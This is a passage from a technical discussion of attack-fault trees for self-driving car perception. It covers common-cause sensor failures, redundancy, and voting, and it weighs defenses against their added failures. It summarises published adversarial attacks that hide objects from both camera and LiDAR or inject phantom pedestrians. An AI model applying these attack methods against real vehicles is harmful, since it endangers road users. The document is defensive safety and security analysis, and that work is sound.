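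The camera is often cheaper to attack. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes posters laid on the road, with a pattern disguised as road surface, that make camera-based detectors report objects that aren't there. Changing what a laser scanner records usually takes laser diodes or an industrial 3D printer. But blinding a scanner can take a cruder attack than planting an object in its data. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on perception, lists overloading the scanner with a strong laser beam as a known method. Blinding the scanner this way would be enough to hide a sign from a car that needs both sensors to agree.

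### One cause for two failures

Multiplying the miss rates was only right because the errors were independent. A common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components, breaks that assumption. A branch in front of a stop sign, for example, blocks the camera and the scanner. If a and b are the sensors' separate failures and c is the branch, then for a car that brakes on either report:

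(a ∨ c) ∧ (b ∨ c) = (a ∧ b) ∨ c

The branch is a minimal cut set by itself, despite the AND gate.

Suppose branches and snow hide 0.1% of signs from both sensors, and the camera and scanner still miss 1% and 2% of signs overall. The car then misses about 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.019 = 0.00117 of all signs, almost six times the 0.0002 calculated earlier. Hidden signs cause 85% of the car's misses, even though they cause only a tenth of the camera's. Buying a scanner that misses 1% of signs instead of 2% would reduce the car's misses by only 8%.

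Reliability engineers often summarise this with the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures whose cause disables all the redundant components together. For n identical components that each fail with probability q, the probability that all of them fail is about

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

With q = 1% and β = 5%, two sensors fail together with probability 0.059% and three with probability 0.050%. If the sensors failed independently, these probabilities would be 0.01% and 0.0001%. The probability stays above βq, or 0.05%, however many sensors of this kind the carmaker adds.

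A shared cause matters most at an AND gate. If a car brakes only when both sensors detect a stop sign, the tree for needless braking has such a gate. An octagonal red advertising board could fool both the camera and the scanner. If the car passes such a board at 0.01% of places without a stop sign, the rate of needless braking is about 34 times the product of the two sensors' false-detection rates.

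Some common causes exist only because the carmaker combined the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to calibration faults, in which the car has the wrong position or angle for a sensor. Each sensor still appears healthy, but their measurements no longer line up. If the car matches two reports to the same sign only when they overlap in space, both sensors can detect the sign correctly and the car can still register a disagreement. A car that requires both sensors to agree then drives past the sign. Software can cause a similar mismatch by freezing or delaying data before the car combines it. A car with only a camera has neither problem, so both belong in an added fault branch.

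An analyst can draw a shared cause by repeating it under each sensor or by using a functional dependency gate. *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (André, Lime and colleagues, 2019) describes this gate as one where a single trigger automatically disables several components, and gives the example of a power failure that takes out an alarm and the security cameras.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) distinguishes redundant sensors from independent ones. If a car merges data from its camera, radar and laser scanner into a single picture of the road, the sensors are redundant but not independent, because mud on the camera lens can affect the whole picture. The alternative is two separate systems, each able to drive the car alone.

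Independence would also make testing much easier. To show that a car misses fewer than one sign in 100 million, a carmaker could show that each of two sources misses fewer than one in 10,000 and multiply the rates. But *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that the errors of redundant neural networks were correlated, even when the networks used different sources of data. The experiments did not cover pairs as different as a camera and a laser scanner, whose errors could be less correlated. The carmaker therefore has to count how often both sources miss the same sign. In a test with 10,000 signs, the car's camera and scanner would be expected to miss two of the same signs if their errors were independent, but the branches and snow raise that number to about twelve.

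### A traffic cone that neither sensor detects

An attacker can create a common cause of failure on purpose. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for a single object that a camera and a laser scanner (LiDAR) would both miss. Stickers hardly affect a scanner because they change only an object's colour, but changing the object's shape alters both the laser measurements and the camera's pixels.

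The researchers used an optimiser to shift surface points on digital models of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car by up to 2 cm along each axis. They had full knowledge of the car's object-detection networks, most of which came from Baidu's open-source driving system Apollo. They counted an attack as successful only if the camera network and the scanner network both missed the object, so no rule for combining the two networks' outputs could have helped.

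In 100 recorded street scenes per object, the attack always succeeded with the cone and the bench, and succeeded in 91% to 97% of scenes with the toy car. Cao and colleagues then moved closer to real driving in several steps:

| Test | Ordinary object | Altered object |
|---|---|---|
| Printed cube, real car, scanner only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Printed cone at about one seventh scale, both sensors | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed by both at 18 of 20 positions |
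| Simulated drive at 30 km/h, both sensors | No crashes in 100 runs | Crashes in all 100 runs |

Nobody drove a real car with both sensors towards a full-size cone, so it is still unknown whether the attack would carry over from the model road to a real one. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Luo Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such attacks are also hard to reproduce because research groups use different set-ups and hardware, although its simulated attacks did work on a physical scanner. The cone experiment is strong evidence that one object can defeat two sensors, but it gives only weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed on another car.

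In the tree, "the camera misses the object" and "the scanner misses the object" now share an attack step, "put the altered object on the road". An analyst who added the costs of two separate attacks would overestimate the attacker's cost.

In one comparison test, random dents of a similar average size made both networks miss the cone in 8% of scenes. Real wear may not resemble random noise, but a battered cone could be a common cause of both networks missing it, without any attacker.

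Smoothing the inputs lowered the attack's success rate only to 66%, though it didn't make the networks miss more ordinary cones. Adding altered benches to the training data lowered the rate for benches only to 69%. Cao and colleagues did not redesign the objects to evade these defenses, but they expect an adaptive attacker to succeed in doing so. Adding radar might make the attack harder, but changing an object's shape can affect radar too.

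### Fusion without an AND gate

Apollo runs a separate network for each sensor and then combines their detections. Many newer systems merge the camera and laser data inside one network before detecting objects. In *Fusion is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked six such networks through the camera alone.

Digitally adding a pattern to an object in recorded street scenes lowered the network's confidence that the object was there from 0.728 to 0.156 on average. All six networks were vulnerable. A pattern on the road, meant to hide everything nearby, worked against only two of them. Mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both misses and false detections) fell from 0.824 to 0.353 in one and from 0.886 to 0.553 in the other.

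So the attack succeeded even though the scanner had measured the object correctly. These networks produce a single output, so the tree needs one leaf, "the combined network misses the object", with a success rate measured for camera attacks. An AND gate over "the camera misses it" and "the scanner misses it" would be wrong here.

The laser data may have helped a little. The same kind of attack cut confidence by 90% in a camera-only network and by an average of 79% in the six combined networks, but the networks also differ in other ways. Patterns on the road did not affect the camera-only network, so a carmaker who replaced it with one of the two combined networks vulnerable to them would add an attack branch along with the second sensor.

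A confidence of 0.156 counts as a miss only if the car's threshold is higher. Lowering the threshold would recover some hidden objects but also produce more false detections. Cheng and colleagues also printed a pattern and photographed it in a real scene with three pedestrians. In 30 recorded frames, they replaced the front camera's pictures with these photographs and kept the original laser data. The confidence fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This tested the printed pattern under real light, but not with a moving car running both sensors.

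### Phantoms that both sensors confirm

Of the 48 studies that Khan, Islam and Hasan reviewed, only 7 present attacks on sensor fusion. Sixteen propose a defense that relies on several sensors, often without testing whether it stops the attack in question. Khan and colleagues think researchers too readily assume that redundancy is secure.

One proposed attack makes the sensors agree on something false. An infrared laser projects the image of a pedestrian into the camera while a second device adds matching points to the laser scan. The two must occur within 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes the same pairing and explains that a cross-check would discard an object that only one sensor detects, so the attacker deceives both.

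Khan and colleagues pasted a pedestrian into a recorded picture and inserted the matching points into the laser scan. The network reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, higher than the 0.43 it gave a real car further away. This is weak evidence for the attack. They simulated the sensor data and built no laser, and many car cameras have filters that block infrared light. The camera half of the attack may also have contributed nothing, because their own review lists the network they used, PointPillars, among those that work on laser points, and they do not report a test with only the scanner deceived.

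*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark based on recorded drives by Waymo cars, may provide better measurements. It simulates attacks that add points to a laser scan or remove them, and it includes detectors that combine the scan with camera images. Added points can create a phantom object and removed points can hide a real one, so a carmaker could use the results for each type of attack in a separate tree.

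### When one pattern fools several models

All the models in an ensemble receive the same picture, so they lack even the physical differences between a camera and a scanner. A pattern designed to fool one model often fools others too, so an attacker can design stickers using a substitute model. For an ensemble, this transfer is a common-cause failure. The pattern probably transfers because models trained on similar pictures rely on the same brittle details.

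Suppose a sticker fools one model with probability 0.8, and any sticker that fools it has a 0.75 probability of fooling each other model. Two models then misread the sign together with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If the second model misread stickered signs only as often as ordinary ones, say 2% of the time, that probability would be 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016. A majority vote among three models does worse than the pair. If transfer to each of the others is independent, the sticker fools the first model and at least one more with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.25²) = 0.75, only slightly below the 0.8 for a single model.

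The 0.75 is roughly the transfer rate Cao and colleagues measured when they designed toy cars to fool one pairing of a camera network and a scanner network, then tested them on the other pairings. It probably overstates transfer between unrelated models, because most of the pairings shared a network.

An adaptive attacker who knows all the models doesn't depend on transfer and can search for a pattern that fools them all at once. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) studied three combined defenses in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Two used components meant to complement each other, and the third joined three independent defenses. An adaptive attacker beat all three combinations with small changes to the image. He and colleagues conclude that combining weak defenses is not enough to make a strong one.

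*ATHENA* (2020) proposes using many more components. Each is a classifier trained on images altered by a particular transformation, and the classifiers can vote on the label. The paper argues for a large and varied set because different transformations worked against different attacks, and it was hard to find two or three that covered them all. That variety helps against existing attacks, but He and colleagues tested ensembles against an attacker who optimises against the whole set. The rate for the attack leaf has to come from that kind of attacker.

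### N-version models

Software engineers had the same idea long before neural networks became common. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system takes a vote of the programs' outputs. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially with the number of versions if failures are rare and independent. Knight and Leveson tested independence experimentally in 1986, and Eckhardt and Lee showed why it can't be assumed.

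Eckhardt and Lee's argument applies directly to models. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen model misreads sign x. For two models developed separately,

P(both misread a sign) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying two models' average error rates underestimates how often both misread the same sign, because the product omits the variance in error rate between signs. That variance is zero only if all signs are equally difficult. Suppose each model misreads 0.1% of easy signs and 9.1% of hard ones, and a tenth of signs are hard. Each model's average error rate is 1%, so the product is 0.01%, but both models misread the same sign 0.083% of the time, even if they share no code.

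Mistakes in a shared specification can also make redundant components fail together. Training labels serve much the same purpose for a model as a specification. If the people who labelled the pictures overlooked stop signs on school buses, every model trained on those pictures may learn to ignore those signs.

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) suggests using different types of model, or training one type on different data, since identical copies could all fail in the same way. Machida has worked on N-version machine learning since 2019, including systems that give several inputs to several models. In the car, a second input could be a picture taken a few metres further on, where the branch no longer covers the sign. Comparing object detectors is harder, because two models can agree that there is a sign but disagree about where it is. *Reliability Characterization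 for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes two reliability measures for this case that can help in choosing models.

A carmaker can also measure how much of the hoped-for benefit a vote delivers. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) does this for programs written by language models, using a ratio it calls redundancy effectiveness:

(reliability of the vote − average reliability of one version) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of one version)

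If three models each read 97% of signs correctly and their errors are independent, a majority vote should read 99.7% correctly. If the vote reads only 98% correctly, the improvement over a single model is about 37% of what independent errors would give.

Votes can also be weighted. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) applies this to the car's own task. If the camera has two votes, the scanner and the map have one each, and braking takes two votes, the car brakes when the camera reports a sign or when the other two both do. With the earlier rates and independent errors, it misses 0.05% of signs and brakes needlessly at 0.1% of places. It misses fewer signs than with a two-out-of-three vote, but an attacker can again create a phantom through the camera alone.

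### Can a vote be less accurate than its members?

Adversarial training usually lowers nominal accuracy somewhat. An ensemble can improve it, because the other models can offset one model's mistakes. When it does, the leaf for misreading an ordinary sign has a lower rate with the defense than without it, so the tree needs no branch for lost accuracy.

The improvement isn't guaranteed, though. Suppose three models each misread 2% of signs:

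- If no two models misread the same sign, the majority is always right.
- If all three misread the same signs, the majority is wrong on 2%.
- If exactly two models misread each problem sign, with the pairs equally common, the majority is wrong on 3%.

The last case is worse than any single model. Real ensembles will usually fall in between, and the carmaker can find out where by using ordinary test pictures.

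A second sensor can help more, because it adds information. In Cheng and colleagues' tests without an attack, the six fusion networks had a mean average precision between 0.724 and 0.886, compared with 0.519 for the camera-only network. Part of that gap may come from differences in the networks' design. The score also combines missed and false detections, so an analyst has to separate the two before entering them in the car's trees.

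### Disagreement as an alarm

The car can also use differing answers as a warning. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a stop sign?", two models disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂ and both are wrong with probability b, then

P(disagreement) = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

Suppose two models misread 2% and 3% of signs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.06% of signs and they disagree on 4.9%. If both are wrong on 1%, they disagree on only 3%. The second pair raises fewer alarms because it agrees on more wrong answers. More varied models catch more mistakes but interrupt the drive more often, and how much harm each interruption does depends on the response to the alarm, as with any other detector.

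A sticker that transfers makes both models give the same wrong answer, so it sets off no alarm. At the transfer rate of 0.75 used above, the alarm would catch only a quarter of the stickers that fool the first model. An attacker who wants to set off the alarm only has to fool one of the two models.

### Waiting for the vote

Running three models that each take 10 milliseconds uses little of the car's braking margin, but a large ensemble can cause as much delay as patch masking unless its models run in parallel. Models running in parallel may share a power supply and a processor, which are also common causes of failure.

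The rule also affects how quickly the car can brake. A car that brakes on either report can act on the first to arrive, while one that needs both has to wait for the slower sensor. With a two-out-of-three vote, the car has to wait for the second report. A laser scanner that turns ten times a second can be up to 0.1 seconds behind the camera, and in that time a car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres.

Sometimes a source doesn't report in time, and the carmaker has to decide how the car should vote without it. If the map drops out of a two-out-of-three vote and the car still requires two reports, the camera and the scanner have to agree, and the share of missed signs rises from 0.11% to 3.0%. If one report is enough, the car misses very few signs but brakes needlessly at 0.4% of places instead of 0.0011%. An attacker who can jam the map's positioning signal can therefore choose when the car changes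 its voting rule.

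## Weighing the security gain against the added failures

A carmaker that has drawn both trees still has to decide whether to install a defense. The low, medium and high ratings in the Gridshield study are too coarse for this, because a "medium" can't be subtracted from a "high". The numbers below are invented. They favor adversarial training, because they include an accuracy loss of only 0.4 percentage points, and most losses measured on benchmarks are far larger.

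| | Ordinary model | Hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Misses an ordinary stop sign | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Misses a stop sign with stickers | 80% | 40% |

### The break-even attack share

Let a be the share of stop-sign encounters in which the sign has stickers on it. The car's total miss rate is then

- with the ordinary model: 0.010(1 − a) + 0.80a
- with the hardened model: 0.014(1 − a) + 0.40a

Adversarial training prevents 0.40 misses per attacked encounter and adds 0.004 per ordinary one. The two effects cancel out when

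0.40a = 0.004(1 − a), or a/(1 − a) = 0.004/0.40 = 0.01

This gives a break-even attack share of a ≈ 0.99%, or one encounter in 101. The defense lowers total risk only if attacks make up a larger share of encounters than this.

| Share of encounters attacked | Misses with the ordinary model | Misses with the hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 1.40% |
| 0.99% | 1.78% | 1.78% |
| 5% | 4.95% | 3.33% |

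At 0.01%, a million encounters include 100 attacks. The training prevents 40 missed signs and causes about 4,000.

In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) derive the same condition. If a defense lowers nominal accuracy by Δacc and raises robust accuracy by Δrob, the break-even share is Δacc/(Δacc + Δrob). They get about 17% for a well-known CIFAR-10 model whose nominal accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. Newer models have a lower break-even share. With Bunzel's average loss of 7.9 points and the leading model's robust accuracy of 73.7%, it would be about 10%, if the ordinary model misclassifies every attacked picture.

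A defense can also be the wrong choice at every attack share. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) reprints a comparison of an undefended classifier with two defended ones. A developer would have to expect attacks at least 7.1% of the time to prefer the more robust defended model. The less robust defended model fell between the other two models in both accuracy and robustness, and was never the best choice. The same would be true of a car's sign-recognition model that missed 1.3% of ordinary signs and 70% of stickered ones. It would beat the ordinary model only above an attack share of about 3%, where the hardened model would be better still.

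Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, use a simpler rule. They assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that attacks have no effect on a robust one. If a is the share of inputs that are attacks, A is the ordinary model's accuracy and z is the accuracy lost by switching to the robust model, the robust model breaks even when a × A = z. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, a robust model is worth using only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. For the car, the rule gives a break-even attack share of 0.4%. The true figure is about two and a half times as high, because the hardened model still misses 40% of stickered signs and the ordinary model gets 20% of them right.

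### A detector with a milder failure

Now suppose the carmaker installs a detector instead. It stops 90% of the sticker attacks that would otherwise succeed, so their success rate falls from 80% to 8%. It also raises a false alarm at 0.1% of ordinary signs. The car then slows down, which does a tenth as much harm as missing a sign. The break-even condition is

a/(1 − a) = (0.001 × 0.1)/0.72 = 1/7,200

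So the detector is worthwhile if attackers reach more than about one encounter in 7,200, while adversarial training needs one in 101.

This result depends heavily on how the detector performs on the road. If attackers redesign their stickers and succeed 60% of the time, the detector prevents 0.20 misses per attack and the break-even share rises to one in 2,000. If each false alarm does as much harm as a missed sign, the original detector breaks even at one attack in about 720 encounters.

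The unit of the false alarm rate matters even more. If the 0.1% applies to each picture instead of each sign, the detector raises 36 false alarms an hour, as calculated earlier. A car that passes ten stop signs an hour has 3.6 false alarms per sign, which together do as much harm as 0.36 missed signs. Half of all stop signs would then need stickers before the detector prevented as much harm as it caused.

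### The argument from rarity

Attacks are rare, the argument goes, so a defense that causes mistakes on ordinary inputs makes the system less safe. Raff and colleagues make a strong case of this kind and recommend against robust models for most companies. Besides the added mistakes, the argument needs five premises:

1. Attackers reach a smaller share of encounters than the break-even share.
2. The success rates from tests also hold for the places and times that attackers choose.
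3. A few attackers can affect only a few encounters.
4. The share of attacks is the same with and without the defense.
5. A missed sign does the same harm whether or not somebody attacked it.

### Are attacks rare?

The evidence that attacks with stickered signs are rare is mostly about motives and easier alternatives, not counts of such signs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) suggests that real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* notes that knocking a stop sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) makes the same point about covering or removing the sign. These judgments are several years old, and better tools for designing stickers would weaken them.

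A defense is also worth less when attackers have easier alternatives. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes unsophisticated attacks as more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. If half of the attackers whose stickers fail put a bag over the sign instead, and the car misses the sign, adversarial training prevents only 0.20 misses per attack, and its break-even share doubles to about 2%. An up-to-date map would help against stickers and bags, and also when the wind blows a sign over.

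*Motivating the Rules of the Game* describes an even easier attack, in which the attacker changes nothing and looks for an input that the model already gets wrong. The hardened car misreads 1.4% of ordinary signs instead of 1.0%, so this attacker has 40% more signs to choose from. In the tree, adversarial training therefore makes the attack step "find a sign that the car misreads" easier.

The car is an awkward case for Raff and colleagues' recommendation, though. They reviewed eight reported attacks and concluded that robust models are most useful after a thief has stolen data about the model, or when customers receive a product that attackers can take apart. Their example of the second situation is the antivirus program Cylance. People worked out which strings of text it trusted and added them to malicious files. A car is also such a product, since anyone can buy one and study the model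 inside it.

Raff and colleagues also recommend checking a random sample of a model's inputs to put an upper bound on the attack share. If the carmaker checks 300 random encounters and finds no stickers, it can be 95% confident that the share is below about 1%, which is enough to decide whether to use adversarial training. For the detector, whose break-even share is one in 7,200, it would have to check about 21,600 encounters. Attacks could still become more common after either sample is taken.

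### Attackers choose the place and the hour

A test averages over many conditions, but an attacker can wait for a favourable one. For the earlier two-component example, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg also calculates the average cost to an attacker who can see the faults before acting. The average is 7.5, below the maximum of 10, because in a quarter of cases neither component has a fault and the attacker does nothing.

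For the car, the condition might be low light. Suppose stickers fool the hardened model 20% of the time in daylight and 60% at dusk, for an average of 40% on a test set split evenly between the two. An attacker who puts them up only at dusk will succeed 60% of the time. If the ordinary model misses 80% of stickered signs in any light, the training prevents 0.20 misses per attack instead of the 0.40 calculated from the average.

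The attacker's choice of when to attack can weaken the hardened model more than the ordinary one, so it doesn't always favour installing the defense. Lechner and colleagues' driving simulations give some reason to worry about this, since adversarial training made the networks perform worse in autumn and at night. The carmaker has to test both models under the conditions an attacker would choose.

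### One pattern, many cars

The number of attackers is a poor guide to the share of encounters that are attacked. Suppose a carmaker's fleet passes stop signs 10 million times a day, and 1,000 of its cars pass each stickered sign daily. A hundred stickered signs then cause 100,000 attacked encounters a day, or 1% of the total, which is just above the break-even share for adversarial training. Two stickered signs, which cause 0.02%, are enough to exceed the break-even share for the detector.

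Attacking many signs is also cheaper per sign. In the earlier cost calculation, working out a pattern cost 5 and putting up the stickers cost 7, so attacking one sign cost 12. If every car in the fleet has the same model, an attacker can reuse the pattern. Attacking a hundred signs then costs 5 + 700 = 705, or about 7 each. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg uses the average cost for attackers who target many similar systems, and the maximum cost for an attacker who makes a single attack with a fixed budget.

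Attacks on a fleet may come in bursts, for instance after somebody publishes a pattern. Bursts alone do not change the break-even share, because the miss rate rises linearly with a. If attackers reach 5% of encounters on one day in 500 and none on the others, the average is 0.01%, and an always-on hardened model still causes far more misses than it prevents. But if the carmaker can switch the defense on for only that day, it gets the benefit without adding misses on the other 499. Cars that carry both models could allow this, although the switch would come too late for those that met the stickers before anyone noticed them.

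### Attackers respond to the defense

Samsinger and colleagues model the choice of classifier as a game. An attacker pays O for each attack, gains R₊ if it succeeds and loses R₋ if it fails. Attacking pays if the success rate is above

μ = (O + R₋)/(R₊ + R₋)

Suppose O is 4, R₊ is 10 and R₋ is 2, so μ is 0.5. An attack is then worthwhile against the ordinary model, where its success rate is 0.8, but not against the hardened model, where its success rate is 0.4.

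Suppose also that attackers can reach at most 5% of encounters. If the carmaker installs the ordinary model, the attackers strike whenever they can and the car misses 4.95% of signs. If it installs the hardened model, they stop attacking and the car misses 1.40%. These are the correct rates to compare, because each is calculated with the attacks that would occur with that model. An analyst who looks at the road after the hardened model is installed finds no stickers, enters a = 0 in the break-even formula and wrongly concludes that the model is harmful, even though removing it would bring the attacks back.

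If both sides choose at the same time, the game has a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The carmaker installs the hardened model in three quarters of its cars, which makes the average success rate 0.5. Attackers reach 0.99% of encounters, the break-even share at which the two models are equally good. The cars then miss 1.78% of signs, so the carmaker would do better to announce that every car will have the hardened model, and keep to it.

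Deterrence depends on attackers who weigh their gains against the effort and risk, and a prankster may not. Samsinger and colleagues expect μ to be close to zero in practice, because computing an attack takes little effort and failed attacks mostly go unpunished. Attackers would then attack either model, and the developer's choice would depend on the largest share of inputs that attackers can reach. If that share is as low as 1%, Samsinger and colleagues say, a developer might reasonably choose the ordinary model even though attackers never stop. For the car, 1% is almost exactly the break-even share. Placing stickers requires somebody to stand at the roadside and risk arrest, so deterrence is more plausible here than for attacks over the internet. But some deterred attackers may target another manufacturer's cars instead, which helps the carmaker but not the public.

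### Misses of unequal harm

Raff and colleagues give the example of a bank that wrongly approves a loan. An ordinary customer may return the money, or a court can order its return. An attacker may have moved the money abroad, so the same mistake can cost the bank orders of magnitude more. An attacker can also choose a road junction where a missed sign is likely to kill somebody, while ordinary misses also occur at empty crossings.

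With unequal harms, the break-even condition becomes

a/(1 − a) = harm added per ordinary encounter / harm prevented per attacked encounter

The break-even share for adversarial training varies widely with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Break-even share |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 101 |
| A miss caused by an attack does 10 times as much harm | 1 in 1,001 |
| A miss caused by an attack does 100 times as much harm | 1 in 10,001 |
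| Ordinary misses rise only to 1.1% | 1 in 401 |
| Redesigned stickers fool the hardened model 70% of the time | 1 in 26 |

The rarity of attacks is therefore a strong argument against adversarial training if attackers cannot reach 1% of encounters and their attacks do no more harm than ordinary misses. It is a much weaker argument against a detector with a mild response, which can be worthwhile when attacks are 70 times rarer. Deciding whether attacks are too rare to justify a particular defense requires comparing the attack share with that defense's break-even share.

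### Failure probability and attacker cost side by side

The carmaker may have no trustworthy estimate of a, but Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's method for attack-fault trees does not need one. It produces a Pareto front, or trade-off curve, which is a list of pairs that each give an amount the attacker spends and the resulting probability of failure. A pair stays on the list only if no other pair gives the attacker at least as high a probability for no more money.

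The calculation uses a binary decision diagram, which goes through the events one at a time and branches on whether each one happens. The order follows what the attacker can see, so an accident comes before an attack step if the attacker will know about it when deciding. The algorithm starts from the ends of the diagram and works back:

- At an accident, it averages the failure probabilities of the two branches, weighted by how likely the accident is, and takes the higher of the two costs.
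- At an attack step, it keeps the pairs for attacking and for not attacking, and adds the step's cost to those for attacking.
- After each event, it deletes every pair that another one beats.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg tried this on an oil pipeline that can leak after a cyberattack or after an accidental failure that the pipeline's protection does not contain. The analysis measures an attack by the time it is expected to take.

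| Attacker's cost | Probability of a leak within a year |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0021 |
| 346 | 0.0040 |
| 541 | 0.0538 |
| 546 | 1 |

Only these four pairs remain from 2³¹ possible strategies. The top row shows the risk from accidents alone. The last two rows show that an attacker who has spent 541 has good reason to spend 5 more.

A similar table for the car uses the costs from before, including the 6 for redesigning stickers to get past the detector:

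| Defense | Chance of missing a sign with no attack | After spending 12 | After spending 18 | False alarms at ordinary signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Adversarial training | 1.4% | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Detector | 1.0% | 8% | 60% | 0.1% |

None of the numbers in this table depend on the attack share, so engineers who disagree about how common attacks are can still agree on all of them. The detector protects far better than adversarial training against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, but less well against one who spends 6 more.

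They may still disagree about which car to build, because the table doesn't specify how many more ordinary misses are acceptable for a given reduction in attack success. Kolb and colleagues found in 2021 that none of the fourteen methods they examined had introduced a new measure for weighing safety against security. Showing safety and security side by side makes the trade-off visible and leaves the decision to a person.

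### Choosing a set of defenses

The carmaker has to choose a combination of the available defenses. Early methods compared defenses by financial return. The 2013 survey by Kordy and colleagues describes trees in which each countermeasure is rated by the defender's return on investment and the attacker's return on attack, and later work that used these two figures as the payoffs in a game. According to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), an analyst can also search an attack countermeasure tree for the set of countermeasures that is best by a single economic measure. The search can skip groups of combinations that cannot beat the best one found so far.

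Fila and Wideł (2020) express the choice of countermeasures as an integer linear program, an optimisation problem with whole-number unknowns and conditions on their weighted sums. *Tackling Cyberattacks through AI-based Reactive Systems* (2023) describes how Fila and Wideł's free software, OSEAD, finds countermeasures that stop the attacker's most cost-efficient strategies within a budget. Wideł (2019) covers both deterministic and probabilistic versions of the choice in *Formal modeling and quantitative analysis of security using attack-defense trees*.

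In a program of this kind, the carmaker would give each defense an unknown x that is 1 if the car has the defense and 0 if not. The budget is then one condition:

price₁x₁ + price₂x₂ + ... ≤ budget

If the only aim is to stop attacks and the budget is large enough, the program has no reason to leave out any defense, even one that keeps the system from doing its job. Wideł's thesis begins with the remark that the only completely secure system is an empty one that does nothing.

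An analyst can add a second condition that limits the total added failure rate. This total is a weighted sum, so it assumes that the failure rates of separate defenses add up, which may not hold for a filter combined with adversarial training. The analyst can correct for this by adding a variable that is 1 if the car has both defenses and 0 otherwise. Its weight is their measured combined failure rate minus the sum of their separate rates.

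### Trade-off curves between attacker and defender

An analysis with a fixed budget applies only to that amount of money. Copae and colleagues calculate the whole trade-off curve between the defender's value and the attacker's. For each set of defenses, they find the attacker's best response, the cheapest attack that still works. In one of their examples, the two attacks that remain when both defenses are active cost 15 and 20, so the attacker's value is 15. A set of defenses is on the curve if no other set costs the defender less without making attacks cheaper, or makes attacks more expensive without costing the defender more.

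The defender's values must have a linear order, meaning that of any two different values, one is better. Money meets this condition, but a pair of price and failure rate doesn't, because one defense may be cheaper while another causes fewer failures. Copae and colleagues leave failure probabilities to future work.

For the car, the options might look like this, with attack success in place of the attacker's cost:

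| Option | Price | Added harm per 10,000 ordinary encounters, in missed signs | Success rate of the best sticker attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0 | 0 | 80% |
| Detector | 3 | 1 | 60% |
| Adversarial training | 4 | 40 | 40% |
| Better map | 6 | 0 | 40% |

If the defender's value includes only price, the better map is not on the curve, because it gives the same protection as adversarial training and costs more. If the analyst keeps price and added harm as separate criteria, the curve becomes a surface in three dimensions. All four options are on that surface, because the map causes no added failures, so the analyst can rule out fewer options.

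The analyst can restore a single ranking by converting failures into cost. If each added miss per 10,000 encounters adds 0.1, the total cost is 4 + 4 = 8 for adversarial training and 3.1 for the detector. The map's cost stays at 6, so it now ranks ahead of adversarial training, as it would with any weight above 0.05 per miss. To choose between these two, the analyst therefore only needs to know whether the weight is above 0.05.

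One can also compare failures first and use money only to break ties. This order is linear too, but it treats a tiny increase in failures as worse than any expense. Only "no defense" and the map would remain on the curve. The detector costs half as much as the map, but one added miss per 10,000 encounters would eliminate it.

### One defense in two branches

The quickest way to calculate a trade-off curve is to work from the leaves up. Each node gets a list of its best combinations, and a gate builds its list by combining those of its children. This works only if the children share no leaves.

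Adversarial training affects the branch for stickered signs and the branch for ordinary ones. Suppose attackers reach 1% of encounters. In units of missed signs per 10,000 encounters, the branches contribute:

| | Ordinary model | Hardened model | Best value in the branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs with stickers | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Ordinary signs | 99 | 139 | 99 |
| Total | 179 | 179 | 139 |

A bottom-up calculation that minimizes misses uses the hardened model in one branch and the ordinary model in the other. It gives 139 misses per 10,000 encounters, but a car with either model alone has 179. The lower figure would be correct only for a car that always detected which signs had stickers and switched models accordingly. A detector that switches the car to a hardened model is meant to do this.

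Prices and attack costs can also be wrong, because a bottom-up calculation double-counts anything that two branches share. In Wideł's running example, a thief needs a bank customer's username and password, and can get both with a single fake website. Copae and colleagues calculated the trade-off curve for this theft, and the attacker's costs along it are 80, 90 and 140 if the two branches share the website, but 90, 150 and 165 if each has its own.

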